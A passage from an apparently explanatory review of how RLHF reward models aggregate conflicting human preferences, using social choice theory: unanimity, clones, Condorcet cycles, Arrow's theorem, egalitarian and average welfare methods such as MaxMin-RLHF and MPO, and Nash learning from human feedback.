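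A small version of the construction shows how. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, and the other third want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Everyone always chooses the answer they value more. There are three answers, P, Q and R, each with a slightly reworded version. The reworded P and Q, which the table omits, each have 0.01 less detail than the originals.

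| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, reworded | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everybody prefers the reworded R to the original, but the reworded version gets a lower reward. P beats Q, Q beats R and P beats R, all by two to one, so the best fit puts Q about midway between P and R. P and Q differ only by one unit of detail, while Q and R differ by one unit of detail and one of warmth. Because the two gaps are about equal, the fit attributes both to detail and almost nothing to warmth. The fitted weights are about 0.46 for detail and 0.02 for warmth, so the reworded R loses more reward for its missing detail than it gains for its extra warmth.

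In this example the two versions of R are nearly identical, so the mistake would do little harm. The theorem shows that the standard method can violate unanimity, but not how often or how badly.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the problem to a limited budget. Disputed comparisons penalise large reward gaps, which keeps the weights small. This limited weight goes mainly to the comparisons that affect the loss most, either because they are common or because the two answers differ a lot, so a unanimous preference between two similar answers has little influence.

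They also proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. However, their counterexamples grow with the model, from eight answers for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The result therefore doesn't show that a particular large model will fail on a particular dataset.

Large crowds seldom agree completely, and Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Violating unanimity would then mean giving a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful. They show that fitting a linear reward does respect unanimity in an idealised case, where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance. This suggests developers could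 prevent some failures by choosing comparisons carefully.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured the problem on real rankings from groups of five people, who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. They sampled 500 groups at a time and fitted a linear reward to 768 features of each statement. The standard method reversed 2.2% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs with a smaller majority.

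Their own method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. It adds a separate correction to each statement's linear reward, and requires the corrected rewards to respect all unanimous pairs and as many majorities as possible. It looks for feature weights that need only small corrections and get few pairs wrong without them. It then discards the corrections, because they can't help score new statements. The researchers counted errors on the same pairs they used for fitting. This favours their method, and it means the comparison doesn't show which reward would do better on new statements.

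### A rule that guarantees unanimity

Taking majority votes before fitting a linear reward can still violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved this for every rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote. Sometimes no feature weights can produce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. Because the rule doesn't use the vote margins, it can't distinguish unanimous majorities from narrow ones and may reverse a unanimous one.

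Their replacement, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses the list of unanimous pairs:

1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. This is its Copeland score.
2. Consider only feature weights that rank every unanimous pair correctly.
3. Give first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score that some of these weights can rank first.
4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the ranking.

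The rule respects unanimity by construction. If the majority votes form a consistent ranking that some weights can produce, the rule returns that ranking. An answer that most annotators rank first always wins, and if an annotator moves the winner up their own ranking, it still wins.

These guarantees assume that every annotator's ranking follows from a weighted sum of the features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no weights rank all the unanimous pairs correctly, the rule can't fill even the first place and returns nothing. The rule also needs the majority's choice on every pair, which a developer would have to estimate from sparse data. Each attempt to fill a place requires solving a small optimisation problem, and ranking 2,000 answers could take about two million of these. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical standard and do not try to outperform existing methods.

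Enforcing one requirement can also break another. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Ge and colleagues show that its linear version satisfies separability. This requires that if two groups each produce the same ranking, pooling them produces it too. But the linear version fails unanimity, and changing it to satisfy unanimity breaks separability.

### Near-copies

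Language models often give the same answer in different words, so a pool of candidates may contain many versions of one answer and only one of another. Voting theorists call such duplicates clones and require that adding one not change the result. The Borda count violates this requirement. In the five-annotator example, A beats B by three votes to two when they are the only options. Adding C, a rewording of B that everybody finds slightly worse than B, gives B the highest reward.

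Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the requirement to rewards. Their version requires that adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any reward, and that the two answers score nearly the same. They proved that the standard method fails this too, and proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble others.

The method places every answer at a point in a space, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. Training multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers.

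For example, suppose the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer, at (0.9, 1), lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy's is 0.395, so their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the original's 0.375.

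Procaccia and colleagues proved that the reweighted method is robust to near-copies if it has the true win rate for every pair and people's rewards change smoothly across the space. They also assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, so people pick between two nearly identical answers almost at random.

This last assumption matters in the five-annotator example, where everybody reliably prefers B to its reworded version, C. If A has half the total weight and B and C have a quarter each, B still comes first, because B overtakes A once C's share passes one fifth. If people chose evenly between B and C, A would stay ahead under either method. Reweighting therefore corrects for the number of copies but not for small differences that everyone notices.

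The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and then played three types of annotator with different tastes:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

In a second dataset, some descriptions focused on restaurants, a topic nearly identical to food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, while the reweighted method's rewards barely changed.

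The Borda count, which adds up each topic's win rates against the others, explains the switch. If the simulated annotators follow their stated tastes, the totals are 1.1 for romance, 1.0 for art and 0.9 for food. Against food, art gets 70% of the vote and romance gets 40%. Including restaurants, a second version of food, therefore adds 0.7 to art's total and 0.4 to romance's, so art leads by 1.7 to 1.5.

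Procaccia and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem. They note that ordinary answers about Paris might not divide so sharply by topic, and they don't claim to know how often near-copies change a reward in practice.

The method also depends on the choice of embedding, distance and space. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers must now decide when two answers count as close, instead of having to find duplicates. An embedding might put two answers close together because they share most of their words, even if they give opposite advice. The method would then treat a disagreement as duplication.

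### Majority winners and cycles

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote between the two. Many theorists think it should rank first. A is the Condorcet winner in the five-annotator example, but the standard method ranks it second. A stricter requirement, pairwise majority consistency, is that the reward should produce the same ranking as the majority votes whenever those votes fit together into one ranking.

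Sometimes they don't fit together. Suppose three annotators have these rankings:

- The first ranks the options A, B, C.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them C, A, B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. The simulated tourists' majority preferences also form one, since romance beats art, art beats food, and food beats romance.

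No reward can satisfy all three majorities, because A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's and C's exceed A's. The standard method gives the three options equal rewards, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the true splits are two to one. Neither majority requirement applies here, because there is no Condorcet winner and no majority ranking.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* cites a result that, with three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The result assumes a probabilistic model of preferences, so it doesn't measure how often real annotators produce cycles. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm if one good answer beats them all.

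### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility theorem about voting in 1951. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, whatever rankings people have. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
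- **Independence.** The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- **No dictator.** No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count meets the first and third conditions, so it must fail independence. In the five-annotator example, three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, which puts B first. If those two change their rankings to B, A, C, everyone's preference between A and B stays the same, but A now comes first with a total win rate of 1.6 to B's 1.4.

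A developer who wants one ranking from any set of annotators' rankings therefore has to give up one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, usually independence. Copeland's rule can still satisfy both unanimity and majority consistency when each answer has its own score, and the theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad. Linear rewards fail for a different reason, which is that their scores for different answers share parameters.

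The theorem also doesn't apply if the rule can use how strongly people feel, or if their rankings follow a restricted pattern. For example, suppose answers differ only in length and everybody prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. Majority votes then always form a consistent ranking, provided the number of people is odd and there are no ties.

### When the standard method follows majorities

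*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing so many requirements, because each pair usually has at most one judge. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, as with majority labels, so the standard method becomes Copeland's rule and gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if there is one.

The condition holds for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. It doesn't hold for MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, or for the parts of Community Alignment where at least ten people answered the same prompt. When several people judge the same comparison, the developer would have to take a majority vote first.

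The larger problem is that "majority" here means the majority of recorded labels, and one label is unreliable evidence of what most people want. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the five-annotator group judges each pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, because everybody prefers it to C and it only needs to beat A. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. The standard method would match the majority of these labels, but their Condorcet winner would be B more often than A, the population's true Condorcet winner.

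For InstructGPT, a single contractor usually ranked all the answers to a prompt, so following the majority on that prompt means copying one person's ranking. But a reward model also learns from similar prompts that other people judged. If it can't tell these prompts apart, it has to fit their combined win rates, and the Borda result applies again. The argument shows that the standard method is consistent with its data under common conditions, but not that it follows the majority of annotators.

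### Losses that produce other voting rules

Instead of changing the labels, a developer can change the loss. In *Differential Voting*, An and colleagues designed one based on Kemeny's rule. If d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, σ is the logistic function and τ is a small positive number, then

Kemeny-style loss = σ(−d / τ)

This is close to 0 when the reward ranks the pair as the annotator did, and close to 1 when it doesn't. The total is therefore roughly the number of judgements that the reward contradicts. In the five-annotator example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts four of the 15 judgements and B, A, C contradicts five, so A comes first.

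An and colleagues proved that, as τ shrinks to 0, the best-fitting reward approaches Kemeny's ranking, or the closest ranking that the model can represent. Training may still be difficult, because this loss is nearly flat for the pairs that the model has most wrong and so hardly corrects them. The Bradley–Terry loss corrects those pairs most strongly.

Their second loss is meant to imitate Copeland's rule:

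Copeland-style loss = −tanh(k × (σ(d / τ) − ½)) + (λ / 2) × d²

The first term favours ranking the pair correctly but levels off, so winning by a wide margin adds little benefit. The number k controls how quickly it levels off. The second term, with a small λ, stops the rewards from growing without limit.

An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, this loss gives the majority's choice the higher reward. The whole ranking doesn't necessarily follow Copeland's rule, though, because each judgement still adds to the loss separately. A unanimous pair therefore has five times the net pull of a 60-to-40 pair, while Copeland's rule treats them the same. When λ is close to 0, the best ranking is again Kemeny's, the one that contradicts the fewest judgements.

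The two rules often choose the same winner, and both always choose the Condorcet winner if one exists. In tests with five to nine artificial options, both losses usually found the winner that the standard method missed. These tests gave each option its own score, so they don't show what happens when a reward model shares parameters across options. An and colleagues list Kemeny's rule as respecting unanimity, but Ge and colleagues' result shows that the rule can violate unanimity when rewards are linear.

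### Whether a richer reward model helps

A reward model that can't distinguish two answers has to give them the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied what changes when the model uses more features. They compared its loss with the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true win rate of every pair, and split the difference exactly into two parts:

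excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, while the loss in agreement comes from win rates that no single set of rewards can reproduce, such as those that form a cycle.

They illustrate this with three answers in a cycle, where each beats the next with two thirds of the vote. If the model uses only one feature, the first and third answers look identical, so it must predict an even split between them. A second feature lets it distinguish all three, but it still can't match the win rates. To do so, each answer's reward would have to exceed the next one's by ln 2, or about 0.69. These differences would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but reward differences around any loop must add up to 0.

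In this example, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward whether there are one or two features, with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. This loss is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two. Adding the second feature reveals the cycle without changing how good the fit is.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic data and on real data, including people's joke ratings and sushi rankings. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that very small and very large representations can both be suboptimal.

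If the larger representation keeps all the features of the smaller one, the model can ignore the new ones, so its best possible fit to the true win rates can't get worse. Any increase in total loss must have another cause, such as imperfect training or a limit on the allowed reward gaps, which the paper's lower bound assumes. The split does show that a better representation can't remove the loss due to cycles. A policy can avoid ranking the options in a cycle by choosing among them at random.

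## Should the reward serve the average person or the worst-off group?

The requirements of fair voting depend only on people's rankings, so they treat mild and strong preferences alike. A developer who also wants to count how much each answer helps or harms people has to decide how to combine those amounts, which economists call utilities.

Halpern and colleagues give an example with two answers. An even answer is worth 2 to everyone, while a divisive answer is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have an average welfare of 2, so a developer who maximises the average has no reason to prefer one. Two other aims favour the even answer. One is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. For one person from each half, it is 2 × 2 = 4 for the even answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the divisive one. The other is the egalitarian aim of making the worst-off person as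 well off as possible. That person gets 2 from the even answer and 1 from the divisive one.

Maximising the average doesn't mean following the majority, as the college example showed. In a similar example from Shirali and colleagues, everybody values one answer at 0.5. 90% of people value another answer at 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. Its average value is −0.1, so a developer who maximises the average would reject it.

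However, the average lets many small gains outweigh a large loss. If fewer than about 4.5% of people found the answer offensive, it would have the higher average. An egalitarian would reject it even if it offended only one person in a million.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

The three aims rest on different assumptions about how people's utilities compare. The table shows what happens in the first example when we change the utilities of the half of people who get 1 from the divisive answer.

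| Aim | Original values | 5 added to that half's values | That half's values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Tie, 2 to 2 | Tie, 4.5 to 4.5 | Even answer, 3 to 2.5 |
| Product | Even answer, 4 to 3 | Divisive answer, 18 to 14 | Even answer, 8 to 6 |
| Minimum | Even answer, 2 to 1 | Divisive answer, 3 to 2 | Tie, 2 to 2 |

The average requires a common unit, so that one point means the same gain for everyone, but each person's scale can start anywhere. The product requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. It also requires positive utilities, so it doesn't work with the −10 above. The minimum requires comparing people's levels of utility to judge who is worse off.

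*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) justifies using the average with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person and society as a whole choose consistently under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so weighting everyone equally still requires a judgement about how much each person's gains count. Amartya Sen objected that a sum ignores how utility is distributed among people, as in the tie between the even and divisive answers.

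Fitted rewards are measured on a scale set by how consistently each person chooses. So averaging them treats someone who picks A 99% of the time as having 4.6 times as much at stake as someone who picks it 73% of the time, although the first person may just be more careful.

### Training for the group that does worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the egalitarian aim, which they take from Sen, into a training method. It protects groups rather than individuals, and it infers the groups from people's choices:

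1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
4. Score the current policy with every group's reward model, and find the group with the lowest average score.
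5. Update the policy to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty for drift, and return to step 4.

For example, suppose one group values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and another has the reverse values. If the policy mostly gives A, the second group does worse, so the next update makes B more likely. Training settles when the policy gives each answer half the time and both groups average 0.5. If there were also a compromise answer worth 0.8 to both groups, the policy would learn to give that instead.

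The experiments in 2024 used simulated annotators and small models. In one, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a crowd in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about positivity. The result shows that pooling can neglect a preference nobody opposes, but it doesn't show how to settle a conflict between groups that want opposite things.

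In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from three pairs of groups with different preferences. The method assigned all 60 training annotators in each pair to the correct group within four rounds. A single pooled reward, trained on one of these pairs, predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy when the groups were the same size. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

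Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. Each cell shows the win rate by group A's preferences, then by group B's.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
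| One reward, ten As to each B | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the lopsided pooled reward by 10 to 15 points for group B. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, where the gains for group B are 8, 2 and 3 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about seven points because the evaluation used only 50 prompts. All six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, but the evidence for an advantage with equal groups is weak.

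Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on a pooled reward serves a group less well than the policy that would suit it best, and that the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. However, any single policy, even one trained for the worst-off group, will fall short for some groups if their tastes conflict. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the egalitarian aim is the right way to distribute the shortfall.

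### Small groups, extreme groups and the choice of groups

The egalitarian aim ignores the size of a group. In the example with A and B, the policy gives each answer half the time even if 99% of people prefer A. Average welfare is then 0.5, compared with 0.99 if everyone gets A. An egalitarian can reply that the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare. A developer could also refuse to treat very small clusters as groups, but the minimum size would then determine who gets protection.

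The number of groups matters too. With one group, the method is ordinary RLHF. As the groups get smaller, the most unusual people have more influence, and if each person is a group, one person can determine the result. The reward model still pools conflicting tastes within each group, so the method can't protect a minority that it hasn't separated from the rest of its group. Aouad and colleagues tested the grouping step with simulated people, though they aimed to raise average welfare. Two groups gave better results than one pooled reward, but results got worse with three or five. They suggest that smaller groups left too little data for each reward, or that the grouping settled on a poor solution.

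Fitted rewards have an arbitrary zero, which creates a further problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that if one group's rewards are lower than everyone else's for every answer, that group largely determines the policy. Suppose one group's rewards are 5 for A and 4 for B, and another's are 0 for A and 1 for B. The second group's reward is lower for both answers, so training produces B. Subtracting 10 from the first group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but training then produces A.

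Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), first puts the rewards on a common scale:

normalised reward = r − β × ln(average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers)

When β is small, the subtracted term is close to the reward of the group's favourite answer, so the normalised reward is roughly how far an answer falls short of that favourite. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards then no longer matters. In the example, A is one point below the second group's favourite and B is one point below the first group's, so the policy mixes them equally. Strong preferences still count for more. If B were worth 10 to the second group instead of 1, the policy would give B about 91% of the time, which is reasonable only if the larger gap means that group has more at stake.

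MPO also avoids a new round of reinforcement learning. It starts with a finished policy for each group and multiplies their probabilities:

combined probability ∝ (group 1's probability)^w₁ × (group 2's probability)^w₂ × …

The weights add up to 1, and a separate optimisation chooses them. Suppose one group's policy gives A 70% of the time, B 1% and a compromise 29%, while another group's gives A 1%, B 70% and the compromise 29%. With equal weights, the combined policy gives the compromise 63% of the time and A and B 18% each, because multiplying penalises answers that any group's policy makes very unlikely. Wang and colleagues report matching or beating MaxMin-RLHF with much less computation, on one task with two aims and another with three.

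They also show that training for the worst-off group is equivalent to maximising a weighted average in which the optimisation sets the weights. A developer could instead choose the weights openly, for example by giving a disadvantaged group twice its share. This would protect the group without letting it determine the outcome alone.

### Why a weighted average may be the only option

Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average is the only well-defined way to combine people's rewards when the data consist of comparisons:

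1. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices, and the constant can be different for each person.
2. The data therefore can't favour one set of constants over another, so the combined ranking should be the same for all of them.
3. If it is, whether a change in people's rewards counts as an improvement can depend only on how much each person gains or loses, and not on where each of them started.
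4. Under mild conditions, such as continuity, the only combinations with this property rank answers by a weighted sum.

The minimum and the product fail this test, because adding 5 to one half's values in the table reversed the rankings they gave. The average passes, as does a weighted average with any other set of weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification. They concede that the choice is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to favour disadvantaged people.

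The argument has two limits. It covers only methods that score an answer from people's rewards for that answer alone. It doesn't rule out MPO's normalised rewards, which also depend on the other available answers, though with these rewards, adding an answer that nobody receives could change the result. The argument also assumes that comparisons are the only data. If people could also say which answers they found unacceptable, for instance, a developer might use that boundary as a common zero.

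### What one or two comparisons per person reveal

An egalitarian needs to know how utility varies between people. With only one comparison per person, a group that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong preferences for each, so the data can't show whether an answer suits everyone or only half of them.

A second comparison from each person can help because it shows which choices the same people tend to make. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent papers that assume a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how those weights vary across the population. A developer could then maximise the average, product or minimum of people's rewards. Another paper gets nearly the same information by asking each person to pick the best of three answers. *Open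 Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats this as ballot design, because the outcome depends on what people are asked as well as on the voting rule.

These results don't refute the argument for a weighted average. A weighted sum of features gives everybody a reward of 0 for an answer with none of the features. This common zero is therefore an assumption of the model, and comparisons can't test it.

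Linking judgements from the same person also helps when the aim is to maximise average reward. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to direct preference optimisation that uses two judgements from each person, which can be about different prompts, to estimate how much people differ and adjust the predicted win rates. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the policy away from middling answers and towards those with the highest average reward.

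If a developer can get a judgement on every pair from every type of person, there is an exact method. Suppose three equally large groups compare A with B. Two have a reward gap of 1.2 in favour of A and the third has a gap of 3 in favour of B, so B is better by 0.2 on average. A still wins 53% of the pooled comparisons. But if the developer keeps only the cases where one person from each group chose the same answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

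P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(1.2 + 1.2 − 3) = e^(−0.6) = 0.55

The exponent is the sum of the gaps, so dividing it by three gives the correct average. But only 8% of these trios agree, so the method discards the other 92% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method that trains the policy directly must also ignore cases of disagreement to reach the right answer. They suggest fitting a reward for each group and averaging the rewards instead.

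They tested the unanimous cases by training Llama 3 8B on simulated choices from three groups that wanted long, short and medium texts. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the standard method. To replace the lost data, they sampled judgements on each pair until all three groups agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

### Recovering the average from single comparisons

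Anonymous single comparisons can't reveal the average in general, but they can if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every person whose values are above the average by some amount, there is another whose values are below it by the same amount. If answers A and B have the same average value, each person who favours A is then balanced by someone who favours B equally strongly, so each answer wins half the time. If one answer has a higher average, the majority prefers it.

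Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator uses this fact. Like the Kemeny-style loss described earlier, it searches for the reward that contradicts the fewest recorded choices, using the same kind of smooth curve, which gets steeper as training proceeds. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

The standard loss can get the average wrong even when tastes are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show that, for linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, the loss weights each person by how unpredictable their choices are. Their formula implies that people's influence levels off as they become more decisive, although they conclude that the method ignores the most decisive people in the limit. Someone whose reward gaps are typically around 10 has about twice the influence of someone whose gaps are around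 1, whereas an average would give them ten times as much.

To test the estimator, they had GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 people, using each person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions, and judge 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. They fitted a linear reward to each imitation and treated the mean of these rewards as the true average. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the standard method disagreed with the true average on roughly 13% of pairs and the sign estimator on less than 8%. The imitated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. But these people differed by only about 10 percentage points in their chance of preferring an answer, so the test is weak evidence of how the method handles sharp conflicts.

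Symmetry fails when the average and the majority disagree. In the college example, the sign estimator would leave out the Pell Grant, just as the standard method does. It would even fail on the example Aouad and colleagues use to criticise the standard method, in which 70% of people gain one point from an option and 30% lose at least three.

### How many repeats the average needs

Without symmetry, a developer can ask people to judge the same pair more than once. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many repeats are needed to rank language models by average utility across users and tasks. They assumed nothing about how one person's tastes relate to another's, or how a person's tastes on one task relate to that person's tastes on other tasks.

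The obvious way to estimate the average reward gap between two options is biased. It estimates each person's gap from their repeated choices, limits each estimate to the range of possible values, and averages the results. The gap of a person with the largest possible value can be underestimated but not overestimated, and asking more people doesn't remove this error. If the two options' average rewards differ by Δ, this method may need a number of repeated choices per person that grows as 1/Δ².

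A better method counts how many times in a row a person picks the same answer, starting from the first comparison. A streak of one scores 1, a streak of two scores 1 + ½, a streak of three scores 1 + ½ + ⅓, and so on, with a minus sign if the streak was for B. With no limit on the number of repeats, a person's expected score is exactly their Bradley–Terry reward gap. If the true gap is 1, the average score is 0.46 with a limit of one comparison, 0.93 with a limit of five, and 0.99 with a limit of ten.

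Because the error shrinks so quickly, the number of repeats needs to grow only as the logarithm of 1/Δ, so each halving of Δ adds roughly the same number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in general. For any fixed number of repeats, they construct two populations that produce the same data but have opposite rankings by average utility. The two-comparison results above avoid this limit only by assuming that a person's choices on different answers follow from the same few weights.

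Most people don't need to answer that many times. Another version of the method randomly decides how many comparisons to use from each person, and gives longer streaks extra weight to make up for those it cut short. The maximum per person still has to grow as Δ shrinks, but the average stays bounded, and in one set of simulations it never exceeded 2.24. The number of people still has to grow as 1/Δ².

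Like the earlier test for persistent disagreement, these guarantees require a person's repeated answers to be independent, so people who remember their earlier answers can distort the results. The method also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in utility, and that the developer knows how noisy they are. Current data rarely contain the necessary repeats. LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per person across all their prompts.

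## Is a single reward enough?

A reward places all answers on one scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Without the drift penalty, a policy trained to maximize the reward would learn to produce only the highest-scoring answer, however many people prefer the second-best one.

Suppose 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B. The fitted reward gap is then 0.04. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 51% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.01. Halpern and colleagues call this loss of variety "preference collapse", and note that it can happen even when many different answers have high rewards.

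Researchers have proposed three main alternatives to a single reward. A developer can train the policy directly on pairwise preferences, keep a small set of conflicting rewards, or use a separate reward for each person.

### Maximal lotteries

A lottery is a random choice among answers with fixed probabilities. The margin of one answer over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero.

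In the three-annotator cycle, every margin is one third. Let a, b and c be the lottery's probabilities of giving A, B and C. Against a rival that always gives A, the lottery gains a third when it gives C and loses a third when it gives B, so its expected margin is (c − b)/3. A maximal lottery's expected margin must be at least zero, so c must be at least b. The same calculation against B requires a to be at least c, and against C it requires b to be at least a. All three must therefore be equal, so the maximal lottery gives each answer one third of the time. Rivals that mix answers add no further conditions, because the margin against a mixture is a weighted average of these three.

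The probabilities differ when the margins differ. Among the simulated tourists, romance beats art by 70 to 30, art beats food by 70 to 30, and food beats romance by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery gives romance 40% of the time, art 20% and food 40%. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always gives that answer, so in the five-annotator example it always gives A, while the standard method favours B.

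Peter Fishburn developed the theory of maximal lotteries in 1984, and an older theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that one always exists. Halpern and colleagues add that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect the result, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is.

### Learning by self-play

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turned this idea into a training method for language models. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. This model can learn a cycle because it doesn't score each answer separately.

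Training is then a game between two policies. Each is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's, and is penalized for drifting from the starting model. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. With a fixed list of answers and no drift penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

A language model has far too many possible answers to solve the game directly, so it plays against versions of itself:

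1. The current policy and an opponent each answer the same prompt.
2. The preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer the policy's answer.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the policy's more successful answers more likely.
4. The developer updates the opponent and returns to step 1.

Training a policy against its own latest version can send it around the cycle. A policy that mostly gives A loses to C, so training can push it to C, then to B and back to A. The 2023 paper's main algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The paper proves that the policy then converges to the equilibrium, at least when training can set each answer's probability separately. It also tests versions for neural networks on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence under more realistic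 assumptions about how a model's parameters determine its answers. It also finds that simple self-play may be unstable, and adds a stabilising step.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Comparisons don't determine average welfare, but they do limit how badly a method can do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare a method delivers. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley–Terry model:

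P(picks A) = σ(η × (value of A − value of B))

The Bradley–Terry temperature η sets how reliably people choose what they value more. With η = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time. The table gives the distortion for large η and unlimited data.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF | At least about η, at most a multiple of η² | Exponential in η, or unbounded |
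| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

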